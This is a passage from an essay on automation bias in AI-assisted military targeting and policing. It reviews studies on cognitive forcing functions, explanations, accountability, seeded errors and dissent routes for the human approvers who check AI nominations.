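The display order mattered less when the animal's life was at risk. When the AI flagged a critical finding, 67 percent of the first group's diagnoses and 65 percent of the second group's agreed with it. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. This somewhat supports the argument that real stakes make people more careful, although the researchers only thought of the comparison after seeing their results.

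Time pressure weakens the effect of having people make their own estimate before they see the AI's. Pathologists did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Without a time limit, they gave more weight in their final answers to their own estimate (0.57) than to the AI's (0.41). Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested also gave their own answers before seeing the machine's. An approver could do the same if the army hid the machine's label at first. The approver would see a recent image and the records for an unnamed site, write down what it seems to be, and then learn that the software had nominated it as a naval facility. Someone looking at the Minab school this way would have seen a football pitch and painted walls, with no label that might lead them to dismiss those details. Staff would need to mix in some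 ordinary buildings so that the approver could not assume every site was a suspected target. Adding one for every ten nominations would lengthen the review by a tenth.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a design step that interrupts automatic agreement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people. The task was to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, and a simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others worked without the AI.

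| Identified the right ingredient | Working alone | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered 19 of them, which is a large effect. Even so, an approver who kept making mistakes at that rate would judge the bad nominations much better with the software switched off. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy overall, because people lost about as much on good advice as they gained on bad. The experiment detected no difference between the three designs, so a button with no enforced wait worked about as well as a half-minute delay.

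People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so an army that lets users choose their own screens may get worse decisions. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised their rate of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 percent. Other people's rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

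The April 2026 review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* still lists forcing among the methods with a positive influence, but later tests have been less favorable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is much closer to a police risk rating than judging a plate of food is.

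Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to check AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and the rest did neither. People asked about assumptions over-relied on the AI less than those asked the what-if question, but not significantly less than those asked nothing, although the paper's summary calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those asked about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with those asked nothing. On this evidence, I would not ask approvers either question.

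A written reminder to check seems to do even less. In a 2001 simulator study of professional airline crews, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that on-screen prompts to verify the automation's output had no effect.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explaining an AI's answers helps people spot its bad reasoning. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions, and the AI was about as accurate as they were. People judged 82 percent of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89 percent when shown the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 percent when the words that had led to its answer were highlighted. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate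 when it was wrong. For book reviews it made them more accurate in both cases, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

The team also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, but they weren't more accurate overall, because doubting an answer didn't help them find the right one.

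In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that such explanations fail because reading them takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 volunteers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. A wrong route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the mistake.

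The line made no difference on small mazes, because people could solve those themselves. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Directions in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw that version.

An explanation is more useful if the approver can check it without repeating the analysis. "Matches 14 features of known ammunition stores" is therefore a poor explanation. "Identified from an image taken in 2015" is a good one, because it takes a second to read and points to the likely fault, an outdated image. But in the maze trials, each maze contained everything needed to catch the error. For the school at Minab, an honest explanation would have been that the database listed it as a Revolutionary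 Guard facility. Checking the database would have confirmed that listing without revealing the error.

### Accountability and second approvers

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students in a flight simulator that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not have to account for anything. Vasconcelos and her colleagues paid 114 people one cent for each correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was higher.

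The effect of holding approvers accountable depends on whom they answer to. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to say it. An approver knows that the commander wants the strike, so he should answer to an inspector who has no stake in the pace of the campaign. The inspector would need time to find out which approvals were right.

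A second approver doubles the staff hours and has done poorly in tests. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as people working alone, and the 2001 study found the same for professional crews. Those crews shared one set of instruments, and one person could assume that the other was watching. A useful trial would compare two approvers who read the same file with two who get different evidence, such as the intelligence record for one and a new photograph for the other. The second pair wouldn't learn each other's answer until both had answered. The trial would count wrong nominations that both approve and sound ones that either refuses.

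### Seeded errors: the example of airport screening

Airport X-ray software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. After the screener flags or clears the bag, a message appears saying that the weapon was fictional or showing what the screener missed. Supervisors can calculate each screener's detection rate during ordinary work by dividing the number of fictional weapons caught by the number shown. Before the attacks of September 2001, the US aviation regulator planned to use these rates to set a minimum standard for the companies that employed screeners.

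The same method would work for nominations. Suppose staff add 20 known false nominations to a queue of 1,000 real ones.

| | Seeded errors stopped (of 20) | Real nominations refused (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous reviewer | 18 | 250 |
| Steady reviewer | 14 | 20 |

A bonus for catching seeded errors would go to the nervous reviewer, who refuses a quarter of all nominations. But if nearly all the real nominations are sound, the steady reviewer is better at telling good nominations from bad, with a *d′* of about 2.6 against the nervous reviewer's 2.0. Any reward therefore also has to count refusals of sound nominations against the reviewer.

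The seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. The steady reviewer stopped 70 percent of the seeds. If investigators confirm that 7 of his 20 other refusals were correct, the queue probably contained about 10 real errors, and he missed 3 of them. The estimate is rough because stopping 14 of 20 seeds is compatible with a true detection rate from about 50 to 85 percent. A command would need several months of results before it ranked reviewers.

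The estimate also fails if the seeds don't resemble the real errors. A reviewer who catches every wrong address might still miss every outdated record. The best seeds would be closed cases in which the army knows what went wrong.

Twenty seeds lengthen the review by 2 percent, but the larger drawback may be that approvers refuse more sound nominations. Wolfe's team, which had shown that people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that rarity makes people less ready to say a target is present but does not change their ability to see it. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback kept people readier to report one when targets became rare again. Seeding would presumably help approvers stop more errors in the same way, by making them readier to refuse.

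Seeded nominations carry a danger that the bomb images projected onto airport X-ray screens don't. A seeded nomination might have the coordinates of a real clinic, so the software must cancel the approval before it reaches a pilot. Seeding one person's queue also tests only that person. In 2015 undercover investigators carried fake weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These attempts tested the whole checkpoint, not just the person at the X-ray screen. A command could similarly plant an outdated record in a copy of its database during an exercise and see whether anybody on the staff removes it.

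### Proposals with little testing behind them

| Remedy | What a trial would measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Wrong and sound nominations refused after 1, 10 and 30 minutes, using closed cases | 167 hours per 1,000 targets at ten minutes each |
| Cap on daily approvals | Seeded errors caught early and late in a shift, at several workloads | More approvers or fewer strikes |
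| Equal paperwork for yes and no | Errors caught, and the share of reasons that are copied text | A few minutes per approval |
| Automatic check for stale data | Outdated entries flagged, false alarms, and errors people miss when no flag appears | Less checking by people |
| Confidential route for dissent | Objections filed and upheld, and objectors' promotions compared with their peers' | Investigators, and delay if the strike waits |

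Minimum decision times have the most evidence, but only for delays of seconds. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) gave people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per decision and found that more time helped them move away from wrong AI advice on questions they knew enough to answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) imposed a ten-second pause only on people whose trust in the AI was high. These results don't show whether ten minutes is better than five. An approver can also let a compulsory ten minutes pass without reviewing anything, so requiring him to open the latest image before the "approve" button works may help more than a minimum time.

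One very large trial gives reason to doubt the usual argument for a cap, which is that approvers get tired. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied mammograms from nearly 1.2 million British women, with two people reading each mammogram. For about half of the women, the second reader went through the batch in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not be tired for the same cases. For the rest, both used the same order. The researchers reported in 2016 that reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. However, those batches held a few dozen cases, and an approver may face hundreds.

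ICE officers, and reportedly British caseworkers, face extra paperwork when they say no. Requiring the same paperwork for approvals removes that penalty, but the requirement is easy to get around because software can now write two plausible sentences of reasons for any approval. A trial would have to check whether the reasons mention anything particular to the case.

Palantir has reportedly added an automatic recheck to Maven without publishing how many false alarms the recheck raises. A War on the Rocks article proposes going further and using AI as a permanent red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could be valuable if the red-team AI draws on different records from the system it checks. A trial would need old target lists with known mistakes, and would compare approvers who see the AI's objections with approvers who don't.

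### Helping someone refuse a policy

Better explanations, recent images and seeded errors would all help a government that wants to arrest strike organisers identify them more accurately. An approver who refused to arrest any of them would score like an extremely nervous reviewer.

Staff can raise an objection of this kind through a dissent route. The US State Department has had one since 1971, and its rules forbid reprisals against diplomats who use it. In 2016, 51 of them used it to argue for American strikes on the Syrian government, and in January 2017 about a thousand signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". A dissent message doesn't pause the policy it objects to while officials read it, so a route for approvers would need to put the strike on hold, as the adapted two-challenge rule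 would. It would also be hard to keep a complaint confidential in a cell of 20 people.

A command could better hide who refused by having the software send each nomination to one approver drawn at random from a pool of fifty. The commander would learn only whether the pool had approved it, and an outside inspector would hold the names. A refusal would have to stand unless new evidence appeared, or the commander could keep resubmitting the nomination until someone agreed. But the commander couldn't ask the approver why they refused, and asking is often how a mistaken refusal gets corrected.

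The approval form could include two questions, whether this is the right target and whether to strike it at all. British targeting doctrine already assigns the second question to a policy adviser. An approver who objects to the policy could then record his real reason instead of inventing a doubt about the evidence. Without legal protection, his answer would be a written admission that could be used against him, so the second question is worth adding only where the first approver to use it would keep his job.

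A cap on approvals limits a policy even if no one dares to refuse. If the law allowed fifty arrests a day on the software's recommendation, a government with a perfect list of 1,000 organisers would need twenty days to arrest them all, which would give courts, newspapers and its own staff time to react. The cap would have to be in a statute, because it would offer little protection if the same government could lift it overnight.

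Hardly anyone has tested these ideas. The closest evidence is the survey in which a reminder of the law made American troops somewhat more willing to disobey an order to shoot civilians. A proper trial would give officers in an exercise an accurate list and a plainly unlawful order to act on it, then count refusals with and without the reminder, the anonymous pool or the second question. The researchers would have to collect the answers without names, because a government could use a record of which officers refused to keep them out of the approval cell.
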